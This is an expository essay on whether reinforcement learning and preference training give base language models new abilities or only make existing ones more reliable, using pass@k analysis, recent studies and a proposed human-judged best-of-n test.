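Prompting shows what a base model can do with help, and repeated attempts show what it can do occasionally. If a base model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts is correct (its pass@64) is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. A tuned model that solves the same problem 60% of the time may therefore just be more reliable at something the base model could already do.

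Nobody knows a model's true success rate, so to estimate pass@k, researchers draw n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the number of correct ones, c. The standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those groups that contain no correct attempt. With ten attempts, one of them correct, and k at 5, there are 252 possible groups and 126 of them miss the correct attempt, so the estimate is 50%. Treating 10% as the true success rate would give 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. That shortcut is too low on average, while the standard estimate is right on average.

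Allowing more attempts per problem can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a tuned model always solves 60 out of 100 problems and never the other 40, while its base model can solve 80 of the 100, each with a 5% chance per attempt. With one attempt per problem, the tuned model scores 60% and the base model 4%. The base model catches up at about 27 attempts and reaches 77% at 64.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. The study compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and image-based problems. The rewards came from programs that checked the answers, not from people's preferences, so this study and the others in the dispute apply to preference training only by analogy.

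The trained models did better with one or a few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate run, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems the trained model could.

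Lucky guesses are a serious problem for this test. Answers in the AIME, an American maths competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would get any given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school maths problems that it rarely solved, and for 5 of 6 AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. Programming results showed the same pattern, and they are harder to explain by guessing because a program has to pass every test.

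Imitation gave a model new abilities, which reinforcement learning apparently did not. A model trained to imitate solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, did much better than its base model however many attempts each was given. This complicates the argument in the Llama 2 paper, which treats imitation as the method that limits how good a model can get. A model can gain abilities by imitating a better source, whereas reinforcement learning depends on what the model itself manages to produce.

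### Getting the gain without training

If reinforcement learning mostly makes likely solutions more likely, a different way of sampling from the base model might have the same effect. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this by giving each complete answer a probability proportional to p⁴, where p is its probability under the base model. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

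Lowering the temperature has a different effect because it sharpens each word choice separately. Suppose an answer can begin with A, which leads to one complete answer with a probability of 40%, or with B, which leads to three with a probability of 20% each. Raising the probabilities of the first choice to the fourth power gives A a weight of 0.4⁴ and B a weight of 0.6⁴, so the model starts with B about 84% of the time. Doing the same to complete answers gives A a weight of 0.4⁴ and B a total of 3 × 0.2⁴, so the model starts with A about 84% of the time. Sharpening complete answers therefore favours openings that lead to one strong solution over openings that lead to several weak ones.

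Sampling this way exactly would require the probability of every possible answer. Karan and Du's program approximates it by writing a draft, picking a random point and having the model rewrite everything after that point. The program keeps or rejects the new version according to how likely each version is as a whole, then repeats. It uses no answer key or reward model, but on maths problems it takes about nine times as many tokens as writing one answer.

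The table shows results for one base model, Qwen2.5-7B. The first three columns give the percentage of correct answers. The last gives the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on open-ended requests, as judged by an AI.

| Method | Competition maths | Programming | Graduate science | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.1 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.3 |
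| Sharpened complete answers | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on maths | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.6 |

Most of the apparent gain in maths from reinforcement learning was available without training, and sampling at low temperature alone accounts for just over half of it. The training-free method's wins over the trained model on programming and open-ended requests are less impressive, because that model was trained only on maths. Comparing the method with a preference-trained model would be a much better test of open-ended work.

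*Power-SMC* (2026) reaches similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster, so slowness may not be a lasting objection to the sharpening method. However, the method does less well on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried it on 60 AIME problems with two newer base models and found no consistent gain over ordinary sampling. Reinforcement learning roughly doubled the smaller model's score on a larger set of 120 problems. With the sharpening method, more of that model's answers got stuck in repetition or never reached a conclusion.

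Zhang and colleagues then looked for the source of the gain. They had the base model write each solution, but whenever its most likely next token differed from the trained model's, they used the trained model's token instead. They replaced about 4% of tokens this way. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, about 90% of the way to the trained model's 19.3%.

The trained model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with the same word raised its accuracy to 13.2%, a third of the gain. One word seems unlikely to teach any mathematics, so this part of the gain looks like elicitation of ability the base model already had. The later choices contributed more, and the researchers could not reproduce their benefit with simple rules, such as inserting "Wait" to make the model reconsider.

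Changing only 4% of tokens could still make a substantial difference, because knowing which tokens to change could be most of the skill. A strong chess player who suggested one move in 25 to a beginner might deserve most of the credit for a win.

### Longer training and combined skills

Other studies do report new abilities. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained a small model for much longer than usual, on a wider range of tasks. They report that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed to solve no matter how many attempts it made. If that holds up, the earlier results may apply only to short training runs on familiar kinds of problems. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) is a direct reply to the question in the title of Yue and colleagues' paper.

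In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used artificial tasks to control what a model already knew. They first taught it simple operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model learned to combine operations in ways it had not practised, including more than two at a time. Imitation training on the same kind of problem did not have this effect.

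Training can seem to add a new ability when it only makes existing skills more reliable. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem in about 0.1% of attempts, so even 64 attempts give it only a 6% chance. If training raises its reliability to 95% per step, it solves the problem 60% of the time. In a pass@64 test of the whole problem, this would look like a new ability, even though the base model could already do each step.

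It is unclear how far this applies to preference training. A program that checks answers will reward a strange solution if the result is correct, but a reward model trained on people's choices may give it a low score. Preference training also often includes a KL penalty, which Yue and colleagues left out of their main comparison of algorithms. Both differences make preference training less likely to produce new abilities. But people can reward partial progress, which a program that checks only the final answer can't do. People taught the simulated hopper to do a backflip this way, starting from clumsy early attempts.

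### A test for open-ended work

Nobody can compute pass@k for summaries or speeches, because they have no answer key. A rough equivalent would be to have a base model make many attempts, let people choose the best, and compare that attempt with a single one by the preference-trained model.

Researchers would first give the base model a good prompt, perhaps in the style of URIAL, so that it doesn't lose just because the task was unclear. It would then write, say, 64 answers to each request. Judges would compare these in pairs, eliminating the loser each time, until one remained. Different judges would compare that answer with the tuned model's, because an answer can win the first stage by appealing to the quirks of its judges.

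The tuned model should also get 4, 16 and 64 attempts in a second round of comparisons. If its lead disappears when both models have many attempts, training probably made good answers more common without making the best ones better. If the lead remains, training is more likely to have added a new ability.

This would take a lot of labor. A knockout among 64 answers takes 63 comparisons, so 100 requests with three judges per comparison would need 18,900 judgments. If each judgment took ten minutes, as it did for WebGPT's contractors, the judges would work 3,150 hours before the final round.

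If the base model's selected answers matched the tuned model's, that would be good evidence that the base model already had the ability. A loss would be harder to interpret, because the judges might have missed the base model's best attempts. Expert judges would help, but they would raise the cost further.

Existing studies come fairly close to testing the base model. OpenAI's summarization and WebGPT researchers both used best-of-n to find good answers from models trained only to imitate people. Ivison and colleagues did the same with their supervised model, and its average score rose by 5.8 points with a 13-billion-parameter reward model and by 10.3 points with a 70-billion-parameter one. So the supervised model was already producing many answers better than its typical ones, and a better reward model found more of them. But these experiments all started from supervised models and used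 a reward model to select answers, so they can't show what independent judges would find in a base model's output.

### Whether reliability counts as ability

If the test showed that the base model's best answer out of 64 was as good as the tuned model's typical answer, one could reasonably say that preference training had added no capability. The knowledge would have come from the base model's training text, and a better prompt or more attempts might have brought it out with less effort. Further training of the same kind would also be unlikely to help much, since less and less would be left to bring out.

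This view is also safer for anyone assessing how people could misuse a model. A tester who sees the model fail a dangerous task once may conclude that it lacks the ability, when a short prompt or a little fine-tuning would let it succeed. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their measure to estimate how much easier it becomes to do something unsafe once a company has released a model's parameters.

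On the other hand, a person who asks for legal advice gets one answer and usually can't tell whether it is right, so a model that is right 5% of the time is useless to her, however high its pass@64. People also judge human ability by reliability, and wouldn't call a surgeon competent because one operation in 20 went well.

Whether a base model "could already do" a task also depends on how many attempts it gets, because no natural cutoff separates "rarely" from "never". Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts clearly has the ability, but success once in a billion is useless in practice, and training that made it routine would deserve nearly all the credit.

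Reliability should count when comparing the model with its contributors, because judges usually see one answer per question from the model and from each contributor, rather than the best of 20 tries.
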